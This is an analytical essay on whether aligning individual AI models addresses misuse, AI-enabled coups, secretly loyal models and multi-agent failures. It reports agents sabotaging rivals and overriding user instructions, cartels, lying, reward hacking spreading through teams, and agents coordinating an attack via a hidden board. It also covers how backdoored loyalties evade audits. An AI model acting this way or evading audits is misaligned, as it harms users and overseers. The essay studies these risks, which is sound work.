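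Vaccines are slower, mainly because they take time to test and manufacture. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but the American regulator didn't authorise it until December. Factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, and trials planned in advance, would save more time than a better design tool. Unlike vaccines, filters and germ-killing lamps work before anyone knows what the pathogen is.

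People who put alignment first can reply that such measures work only up to a point. Suppose each infected person would pass a virus to three others, and clean air and masks prevent 70% of those infections. Each case then leads to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new ones, so the outbreak shrinks. If an attacker with a more capable AI produces a virus that each person would pass to six others, the same measures leave 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 new cases per case, and the outbreak grows. On this view, only defenders with equally capable AI can keep up, and they have to be able to trust that AI.

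The reply is most convincing in cybersecurity, where attacks can move too fast for people to approve each response. It is weaker in biology. AI could help identify a new virus and propose treatments, but people would test those treatments before using them, so the AI wouldn't need to be perfectly trustworthy. Even in the example, the defenders could stop the second virus if they prevented 85% of infections instead of 70%, which they could do mostly by fitting more filters and handing out better masks.

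Attackers also need reliable AI, because a model that wanders off its task or misreports its progress is less useful to a criminal who wants to leave it running for a week. Once alignment methods are public, people can use them to make an open-weight model more obedient to whoever runs it. Guest and colleagues still expect alignment work to do far more good than harm, as long as governments also keep powerful models away from malicious users and make society harder to attack.

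## Does alignment make power grabs harder or easier?

Keeping powerful models away from malicious users doesn't help if the person in charge of the models is malicious. Someone who wants to overthrow a government with AI needs AI that does what they want, so progress on alignment could help them. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that alignment is the bottleneck for every other AI risk.

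Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize a state. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. Someone could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it against everyone else. All three depend on AI that beats the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning and hacking. Davidson and his co-authors think that even established democracies would be at risk, whether or not anybody solves alignment.

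### Why coups have needed many people

In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson tells Filan that there are two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to take power suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, somebody already in office removes the checks on their power one at a time, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. His main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020.

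Davidson takes his account of military coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. They seize radio stations to announce their victory, or they gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A minority can win this way because the soldiers who oppose the coup don't know they are the majority.

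Even a minority is a lot of people, and any of them could refuse or warn the government. Suppose each recruit has a 2% chance of reporting the plot (an invented figure). A plot with 100 recruits then has about a 13% chance of staying secret (0.98^100), compared with about 90% for a plot with five. People who seize power also need others to keep the country running. In Ghana, one military regime became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

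AI could replace both the recruits and the workers. Human soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd each decide whether to obey, but robots running the same model would probably all make the same decision. If developers have reliably trained that model to refuse, it could be a better safeguard than the soldiers' consciences, but if they haven't, there may be no safeguard.

### Openly loyal AI

Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be unconditionally loyal to leaders by default, because the public and the press will closely watch any AI that governments put in charge of weapons. But leaders have obvious reasons to want loyal systems, and often a respectable argument for them. A head of state who commands the armed forces can argue that military robots should follow their commander's orders. In a crisis, officials may rush to buy the robots without settling how they should respond to illegal orders.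 Davidson told Filan that programming such robots to obey only the head of state might be completely legal under current law.

On this route, alignment in Christiano's narrow sense makes a coup easier. A president can't stage one with robots that might ignore orders or attack the presidential palace. Guest and colleagues explain that alignment helps a bad principal by making the system more useful and reducing the risk that an accident will harm the principal. The same techniques could produce robots that obey the courts, but only if somebody with enough power insists on it.

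Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it but still too dangerous for everyone else. Suppose deployment would earn the developer $10 billion and bring society as a whole $20 billion, while a catastrophe would cost the developer $50 billion and society $1 trillion. The developer profits on average if the chance of a catastrophe is below 20%, but society benefits only if it is below 2%. At 30%, the developer doesn't deploy the system. If alignment work cuts the chance to 10%, the developer deploys it, and society loses $80 billion on average.

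In this example, enough alignment eventually gets everyone safely across the valley, but if the principal is planning a coup, making the system more obedient only makes the coup safer for the plotter. Forethought notes that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. They might attempt one with AI that only seems obedient, and the coup could succeed for a while before the AI took power for itself. Alignment work that removes only the visible faults would therefore be especially dangerous.

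Guest and colleagues also suggest licensing the developers of powerful AI. This could keep such systems from criminals, but it would do little to stop a government that is itself the bad principal, and might give that government more control over its rivals. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed limits on access to computing could concentrate power.

### Secretly loyal AI

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty if somebody has deliberately made it advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without disclosing this. An ordinary backdoor makes a model respond to a fixed trigger in a fixed way. With the broadest kind of secret loyalty, the attacker instead gives the model a general goal and the model works out how to serve it, according to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*.

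Forethought is most worried about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive could replace the research staff with obedient AI systems, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive, without any other human needing to know. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, one of which an army might eventually buy.

AI companies are already moving towards the conditions this plan needs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures on how much research they delegate to AI. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Senior staff still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo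 and colleagues are mainly concerned that misaligned AI could exploit the lack of human review, but a disloyal executive could exploit it too.

The closest public case to a secret loyalty is Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. His company xAI said this was unintended. The behavior shows how a secret loyalty might look from the outside, though it wasn't one if xAI is right.

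Anyone who wants to give a model a secret loyalty also faces an alignment problem. Dave Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, imagines an attacker who wants Claude to lean subtly towards North Korea's view on a few subjects. The attacker might instead get a model that supports authoritarian regimes generally, which people would soon notice. The loyalty would also have to survive any later training. Better methods for giving models precise and lasting goals would therefore help attackers as well as honest developers. Banerjee doubts that imprecision will hold attackers back for long, because recent experiments have produced models with narrow loyalties that behaved as intended.

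### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

Defenders of alignment research reply that the tools for detecting misalignment also detect secret loyalties. This seems right about the tools, since in both cases auditors are looking for a goal that the model conceals. The protections around training overlap too. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a disloyal employee and a misaligned AI would both tamper with training through direct access to the data and equipment.

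The tools don't yet work very well for either purpose. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then got ten guesses at what each model was hiding. It succeeded 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation and 58% with the best tool. On the models hardest to audit, it averaged 22%, and no tool added more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary conversation often failed to bring out the secret loyalty at all. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model they used, might do better.

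In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open-weight models to favour one politician under narrow conditions and to act normally otherwise. They then tried to detect the loyalty using only the models' answers. Their standard questioning methods never exposed it unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about. When the auditor did know, direct questions exposed it in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models.

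Asking many questions could make up for those low percentages. If each question has an independent 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, an auditor who asks 30 questions about the right person has about a 96% chance of exposing it. Auditors could check everyone who most needs checking, because Banerjee counts only about 25 such people, mainly leaders of AI companies and senior officials in a few countries. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful training examples with many more ordinary ones, direct questions exposed the loyalty at most once in 30 attempts, and never on one model. Models that were never trained to be loyal also sometimes give answers that look loyal, so auditors need a clean model for comparison.

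Checking the training data worked better. In a random sample from the most diluted mix, in which about 3% of the examples were harmful, an AI monitor gave three examples its highest concern rating, and one of them was harmful. Finding one harmful example would be enough to start an investigation. But Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may learn to craft data that looks innocent, and outside auditors can check the data only if the company shares it.

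A newer method, described in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), looks promising. It retrains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour. Models that already had the behaviour picked it up much more readily than models that didn't. The method worked on models where ten other ways of drawing out the behaviour had failed. Auditors have to guess what to look for, so the method suits cases with a short list of suspects. Kane and colleagues tested it on seven AuditBench models, including one that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, but not on the one that secretly favours Russia. They also didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

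Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are nevertheless easier to defend against than misalignment. Besides the short list of suspects, he gives four reasons:

- The attacker's method may leave traces that defenders can learn to recognise by trying it themselves. He calls this a weak claim.
- The attacker will probably have to give instructions to an AI researcher in plain language, so defenders can monitor what people ask for even if they can't follow what the AI does.
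- Different companies' models are unlikely to serve the same person, so they can check one another. Misalignment might affect all of them at once.
- If defenders catch an attacker, they can dismiss or prosecute that person, but catching one misaligned model doesn't stop training from producing another.

These are good reasons to expect that an honest company could catch a disloyal engineer, but they are much weaker against the people Banerjee fears most. He points out that company leaders can bypass security and monitoring, so a guilty chief executive might control the records of what people asked the AI to do. It is also unclear who inside the company would dismiss that executive. Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the others, which would make it harder for rival models to check its work. He also isn't confident that companies have the monitoring his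 argument depends on.

A company normally wants to know whether its AI is misaligned and might turn on it, but its leaders won't want anyone to find a secret loyalty they built into the model themselves. Better auditing tools therefore reduce the risk of secret loyalties only if independent auditors can use them and have enough access to the model and its training.

Even independent audits could make a power grab easier. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that a well-meaning company might secretly keep a way to disable its systems in case a government tried to use them to seize power. An audit that removed every secret loyalty would also remove this protection.

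### Exclusive access

A small group could also seize power with AI that nobody else has. The group could use it to hack into military systems, design weapons in secret, or get much better political advice than its opponents. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Rising costs and faster AI research could leave only one or two leading developers, and a government might merge them into a single national project. Company researchers now need access to the strongest models for their work, but if AI does that work, only a few executives may still have access. Outsiders may not know how capable those models are. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies' reporting on the research they delegate to AI is voluntary and sporadic.

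Alignment research has little direct effect on who gets access to powerful models, because laws, competition and company rules decide that. Safety measures can also restrict access further. Anthropic offers its strongest cybersecurity model only to chosen defenders, which reduces misuse but leaves fewer people with its abilities. Forethought recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several independent organisations so that they can keep one another in check, while Guest and colleagues want fewer actors to have the most dangerous systems. A reasonable compromise might be to give access to courts, legislatures and outside auditors but not to everyone, though each additional user would still add to the risk of misuse or theft.

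### Could AI refuse to help?

Another reply is that developers can align AI with the law or a published specification rather than with whoever gives the orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) says this proposal would give agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for proof that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before they get government power.

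An army of such agents would seriously obstruct a general who wanted to storm the parliament. Developers would have to make the agents follow the rule even when a clever commander tried to get around it. That would be an achievement of alignment research, though not alignment in Christiano's narrow sense.

Law-following AI would do less to prevent an executive coup, because a president who controls the legislature and the courts can change the law first, and the AI would then follow the new law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems follow "appropriate legal rules, principles, and methods", but somebody has to decide which rules are appropriate, and the authorities may disagree about that in a constitutional crisis.

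A specification has similar problems, and a company can usually change one more easily than a government can change a constitution. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers want an AI researcher to follow ethical rules as well as the law, but managers object that this would hurt productivity. As a result, the AI will follow any legal instruction, including one to put secret loyalties into its successors. Forethought therefore wants specifications to rule this out explicitly.

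Someone with full access to a company's model can also remove its rules, just as attackers can with an open-weight model. Forethought wants security strong enough to stop a company's senior executives from doing this, and wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers. It admits that powerful leaders could undo many of the safeguards it proposes, but expects that no one person could undo some of them, such as government oversight.

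Developers could try to train a model to resist a corrupt executive's attempts to change it. Banerjee raises this possibility but isn't sure it would work. Such training would also make honest mistakes harder to correct, because the model might resist a safety team's changes too.

Refusing to take part in a coup may not be enough to stop it. Davidson suggested to Filan that a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. To prevent this, the other 90% would have to judge which side is lawful and defend it. People may be reluctant to trust AI with that decision, and a mistake could start a civil war.

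### Takeover by people and takeover by AI

A misaligned AI could also seize power for itself. Defenders of alignment research can fairly argue that rules against coups are useless if the AI doesn't follow them. Davidson considers AI-enabled coups about as important as AI takeover but much more neglected. Even if a takeover by people were only a tenth as bad as one by AI, he thinks the risk would be worth working on because it is so neglected.

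One objection is that preventing coups would be a mistake if a coup ended the race to build AI and so removed the risk of an AI takeover. Suppose a coup would destroy 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and the chance of a takeover is 20%. Removing that risk would save 20% of the future's value on average, which is more than the coup would destroy.

The two risks are probably linked, though the objection treats them as independent. Someone who stages a coup with AI has to give the AI enough power to take over a country, and can't easily find people to supervise it, since most would oppose the coup. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment has worked, and that the danger of an AI takeover is zero if it has and 40% if it hasn't, which gives the same 20% overall. The coup then makes things worse in both cases. If alignment has worked, the coup causes the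 10% loss and prevents nothing. If it has failed, the plotter hands power to an AI that keeps it, which raises the danger from 40% to nearly 100%.

Real cases would be less clear-cut. A misaligned AI might leave the plotter in office as a figurehead for years, so an apparently successful coup would not prove that the AI was aligned. A coup in one country also might not end the international race.

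The link between the risks also helps to show when alignment work reduces the total danger. Let *a* be the chance that alignment works, *t* the chance of an AI takeover if it doesn't, *k* the chance of a coup if it does, and *d* how bad a coup is compared with an AI takeover. The expected loss is

(1 − *a*)*t* + *akd*.

Raising *a* by one percentage point reduces the loss by *t* − *kd* points. If *t* is 40%, alignment work would do harm overall only if *kd* were more than 40%. Once alignment worked, coups would have to be more than 40% likely if they were as bad as AI takeovers, and more than 80% likely if they were half as bad. Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be worse, but the condition is still hard to meet. Alignment work probably reduces the total danger even though it makes some coups easier.

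That doesn't make alignment the bottleneck. Suppose *a* is 50%, *k* is 25%, and coups are as bad as AI takeovers. One percentage point of progress on alignment reduces the expected loss by 0.15 points, while cutting the chance of a coup by one point reduces it by 0.5. If coups are a tenth as bad, the reductions are about 0.38 and 0.05 points, so working on alignment is better unless preventing coups is more than seven times easier.

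## If every AI served its own user, would cooperation follow?

A coup needs somebody who wants to seize power, but AI might also do harm that nobody wants if every system serves its own user and the users are competing with one another. Critch's March 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* described several ways this could end in human extinction. Christiano, Kosoy and the researcher Carl Shulman replied that his stories were really about badly aligned AI, and that aligning each system with its user would prevent most of them.

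### Companies that outrun their boards

In Critch's main story, companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions. It works so well that managers leave nearly everything to it, and companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade materials, construction and utilities with one another until they no longer need anything from outside. Human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and everyone enjoys cheap goods. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, nobody can shut the companies down, and they gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

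Critch told this story in four versions. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, so stricter countries relax theirs. All four end the same way because the pressure to compete is the same. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. People could respond by giving every AI strong preferences against pushing humans aside, or by reducing the pressure to compete. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

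### Are the companies just misaligned?

Christiano couldn't see why a company aligned with its shareholders would behave this way. It would automate, trade and produce as much as the others, but hand the proceeds to its shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Kosoy similarly argued that the software in the stories doesn't serve the goals of the people who own it.

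Critch replied that the trouble starts with a choice by the boards. At first, the AI running a company meets its board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board insists. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping the meetings, but they fail to agree, perhaps partly because of antitrust law.

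Christiano still called this misalignment. To him, an AI that does good things only while somebody is checking, and understands that its other actions will lead to its owner's death, is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. He seems right about the end of the story, where the AIs let their owners suffocate, but Critch is more convincing about the beginning, where each AI follows an instruction that its board has good reason to give.

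They also disagreed about how much a company or country loses by caring about people. Christiano thought it was very little. Suppose most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income and one group reinvests only 95%, spending the rest on human welfare. If wealth grows in proportion to reinvestment, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group's wealth has grown about 6,900-fold. It has lost less than a third of its share of the world, and its members are thousands of times richer. (Christiano's rough estimate was that it would lose about half.)

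Critch worried about a different kind of loss. Within one country, a faction that values efficiency above everything else might make the country slightly more productive. Rival countries would copy it, and each step would be too small to make their leaders cooperate to stop the trend. Christiano asked why that faction would do better than people who care about human welfare but invest just as heavily. He wanted a concrete example, and Critch planned another post to clear up the confusion.

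### Could aligned AI arrange the cooperation?

Kosoy accepted that AIs serving different users might do badly together, as fishermen do when they all overfish the same sea. But she argued that people with aligned AI could ask it to design AI that cooperates better. An uncooperative AI would also have a reason to redesign itself, as long as it saw some chance that the others would do the same, because cooperative AIs can make deals that benefit them all. She thought it plausible that aligning individual models would largely solve cooperation too.

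Shulman argued that cooperation was possible because power is concentrated in a few governments. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill them. A handful of governments could then agree to slow down and still be far ahead of everyone else.

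Shulman concluded that reasonably good one-to-one alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk". He thought the more important coordination problems were among humans while they were still developing the AI. He acknowledged that his argument would weaken if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

### Two loyal agents and a bad result

The prisoner's dilemma from game theory shows how Critch's boards could go wrong even with perfectly loyal AI. Suppose two delivery companies, Ash and Birch, each have an AI chief executive that wants exactly what its board wants. Each board can review the AI's major decisions every week or let it act alone. The invented scores below show how much each board likes each outcome, based on both profit and its wish to stay in control.

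| | Birch keeps reviews | Birch drops reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash keeps reviews** | Ash 6, Birch 6 | Ash 1, Birch 8 |
| **Ash drops reviews** | Ash 8, Birch 1 | Ash 3, Birch 3 |

If Birch keeps its reviews, Ash gets 8 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping them. If Birch drops its reviews, Ash gets 3 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. Ash does better by dropping its reviews in both cases, and the same is true for Birch. Both AIs therefore advise dropping the reviews, and both boards end up with 3 when they could have had 6. The AIs can explain all of this honestly in advance without changing the result.

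An enforceable agreement would change this. Suppose both companies sign a contract with a 3-point penalty for dropping reviews. Ash would then do better by keeping its reviews, whether Birch keeps its own (6 points instead of 5) or drops them (1 instead of 0). Any penalty above 2 points is enough if inspectors catch every violation, but it has to be above 4 if they catch only half.

The companies might cooperate without a contract if they face the same choice every month and can see what the other did. For example, each could keep its reviews until the other drops them, and then drop its own for good. A company that drops its reviews first would gain 2 points once and lose 3 points in every later month. Cooperation is then worthwhile if the chance of another month is always at least 40%. But it fails if one company can hide that it has dropped its reviews, or if a short lead is enough to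 put the other out of business.

Christiano's objection is, in effect, that the table's numbers are wrong. The boards dislike dropping reviews only because they expect their AIs to drift. If an unreviewed AI reliably kept doing what its board wanted, both boards might score 7 when both dropped their reviews, and there would be no dilemma. Alignment research could therefore solve this problem without negotiation. It wouldn't help if the boards competed by doing something that loyal AI doesn't make less harmful, such as polluting.

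### A war that loyal advisers fail to prevent

Critch's post also describes a "flash war", in which two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but the danger also comes from the policy of answering threats with threats.

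Another commenter turned this into a counterexample to Shulman's argument. In this version, leaders wrongly believe their AIs are good at military strategy. The AIs honestly advise them to commit to instant retaliation, and everyone expects the threat to keep the peace. When it fails, the fighting moves too fast for the leaders to stop it. Nobody has knowingly taken a huge risk, and no AI has betrayed its principal.

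Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand their weapons to systems that bad at predicting a catastrophe. The commenter answered that leaders might see AI outperform people in many other areas and assume it was just as good at this, especially if they were under pressure to deploy it. The example does show that the advisers have to be competent at dealing with other AIs as well as loyal. How likely the scenario is depends on how uneven AI's abilities are when armies start to rely on it.

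### Institutions that stop needing people

Shulman's argument also assumes that AI advisers serve the people who would lose power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this. They first explain that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably satisfied.

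If AI replaces that work, the reason disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has little incentive to represent its citizens. The companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. In a milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their say over the economy. In the worst one, they can no longer afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual systems are "not sufficient" to prevent this, and that nobody has a plausible plan that would.

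One reader objected that we would simply ask aligned AI for advice, and if it predicted that a form of government would leave humans powerless, we would choose a different one. Kulveit asked who "we" would be. He thinks that presidents and chief executives often serve the institution they nominally lead, and that institutions will align AI with their own interests. He imagines an AI adviser that politely confirms the problem and says the government needs massive reform. But it refuses to help because undermining the government would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

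Kulveit sees two possibilities for a government's AI. If it serves the state as a whole, officials may end up approving decisions that no human has really made. If it serves a particular person, such as the president, the country is heading toward dictatorship. A third possibility is that different AIs could serve the courts, the legislature and individual citizens, but somebody would have to set this up while citizens still had the power to insist on it.

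He compares the first possibility to Britain's tax office, which still collects money in the king's name although the king no longer has much say over it. Another reader pointed out that kings lost this power through open conflict. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover, after which monarchs elsewhere sensibly gave up power, than like gradual, unnoticed disempowerment.

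*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most detailed case against the theory. The essay argues that people would still own companies, land and computers after wages disappeared, and could have AI invest for them. Governments could also tax AI income and share it out. This points to a world where a few owners are extremely rich, but some humans still have power. Only a few dozen people would control the leading states and AI companies, and it is hard to see why they would compete until they all lost control if truthful AI was warning them. The essay puts the chance that every human loses power despite successful alignment at roughly a tenth of the chance of extreme power concentration or of a misalignment catastrophe.

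Kulveit replied that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. Someone who loses their savings can recover if they can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on investments can't. He also thinks culture shapes what people want, so AI that produces most culture could persuade even wealthy people to give up power.

The essay's estimate is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers only outcomes in which *everyone* loses power. For the billions of people who own very little, it makes little difference whether the economy has escaped all human control or is controlled by a few dozen owners. The essay agrees that ordinary economic and political pressures could leave a few owners in control without anybody plotting a coup.

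The essay also suggests leaving much of this problem for later, since people could watch it develop and use aligned AI to respond. That seems reasonable for technical questions, but by the time the problem is obvious, citizens may already have lost the economic importance that makes governments listen to them. In trying to defend the theory, the essay adds that if customers choose flattering AI, companies may stop offering truthful advisers even though they know how to build them. Two countries may also fail to verify each other's AI, because neither will let an unverified AI inspect its systems. The essay describes this defence as more convincing than expected but still doesn't rate the danger as high.

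### What happens when AI agents get in each other's way

Experimenters can now test some of these arguments on real AI agents. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work, for example by locking one another's accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs.

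With Claude Mythos 5, however, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never ended. This improvement gives some support to Kosoy's hope that capable AI will learn to cooperate. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave way. But to settle the conflict this way, they had to abandon their users' instructions. An AI that compromises well may therefore have to be less obedient to its user, at least until it can ask for permission.

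Agents were much quicker to cooperate on prices. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market, gave them the same costs and told each one to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a private channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. They escaped a dilemma much like the one facing Ash and Birch, probably helped by being able to see when a competitor cut its price. The agents served their principals well, but customers would have paid higher prices.

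In another experiment, agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Because copies of one model act alike, they can exhaust a shared resource faster than a more varied group of people would.

Training an AI to protect its own side can also make it worse for everybody else. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and run a business, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated market. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for a later model. Anderson expects developers to struggle to make agents that others can't exploit but that don't start needless conflicts.

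### Teams that behave worse than their members

Agents that all work for the same principal should cooperate more easily, since they have no conflicting interests to settle. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single copy of the same model on 12 business tasks. Two were software projects, and the other ten were consulting assignments that drew on real American enforcement cases. One assignment, for example, was to increase a bank's profits, and it drew on a case in which a lender had discriminated against borrowers.

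Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly by how well proposals followed Anthropic's published principles. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 out of 1 for ethics, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. About a fifth of the gap in the automated scores came from single agents refusing more assignments.

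Dividing up the work seems to have caused much of the rest. An agent that only calculated costs didn't consider who might get hurt, while an agent working alone had to think about the whole plan. Some team members raised ethical concerns by email, but their teammates ignored them and then left them out of the discussion. In a software project, one agent approved a colleague's plan to promote misinformation even though it had itself designed a more balanced system.

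In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads through teams. He ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and fixed the design of each one in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. He told them not to write code just to satisfy that test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. He counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

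When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their colleagues' work. When the record showed that the system had accepted a colleague's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, even though nothing was labelled "accepted". Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

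Catching cheats didn't reliably stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest colleagues worked much better if they came early. With one cheater in a team of six colleagues and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

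### Is the fault in the group or in each model?

A defender of single-model alignment can reasonably say that Vaid's agents were poorly aligned. They broke an explicit instruction, so they weren't trying to do what their principal wanted. Even among agents working alone, without seeing anyone else's code, 30 of 68 cheated when Vaid told them the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If one model can resist the pressure completely, better training might fix the others.

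But a developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna only on its own, without that sentence, would have seen a cheating rate of 7% and not known it could rise to 94%. One good result for Claude isn't conclusive either. Vaid mentions another study in which the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He also tested only programming problems with a single faulty test, planted the first cheat in most cases, and used just one model in the first 14 experiments. In the large networks, cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

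Shen and colleagues tested more directly whether a better model makes a better team by repeating their experiments with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. On the consulting tasks, the ethics gap between teams and single agents shrank from 0.48 to 0.05. The gap almost vanished on a software project about treating sepsis, but it stayed at 0.14 on one about recommending news, because the upgrade improved single agents and teams equally. They found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models, and GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams. Improving individual models therefore seems to fix much of the problem but not all of it, and developers can't tell how much without testing the teams.

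Evidence from real incidents is similarly mixed. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, coordinating through a hidden message board. At least one agent gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Anderson thinks the group made matters worse, but that agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse.

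An earlier espionage campaign is a clearer case of a group-level failure. The attackers used Claude to divide their operation into harmless-looking tasks, which they gave to other copies of Claude. Even a well-intentioned agent that sees only one of these tasks has no particular reason to refuse it. To stop the attack, somebody would have had to look at what all the agents were doing together.

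## Are technical researchers best used on alignment?

A defender of single-model alignment can accept that misuse, coups and badly behaved teams of agents need their own remedies, and still argue that technical researchers should leave that work to others. Few people can train a neural network and work out why it misbehaves, so on this argument those who can should work on alignment and leave work such as treaties to people who understand it.

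### Who should do which job

The argument is about comparative advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine learning researcher can produce in a year either 10 units of alignment work or 6 units of coordination work, such as helping governments agree on limits for AI. A policy specialist can produce either 1 unit of alignment work or 5 units of coordination work.

The researcher is better at both jobs, but who should do which depends on how much alignment work each person gives up to do coordination. The researcher gives up 1.67 units of alignment work for each unit of coordination work, while the specialist gives up only 0.2. So the researcher should do alignment unless a unit of coordination work is worth more than 1.67 units of alignment work, and the specialist should do coordination unless it is worth less than 0.2. If they swapped jobs, they would produce 1 unit of alignment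 work and 6 of coordination work instead of 10 and 5.

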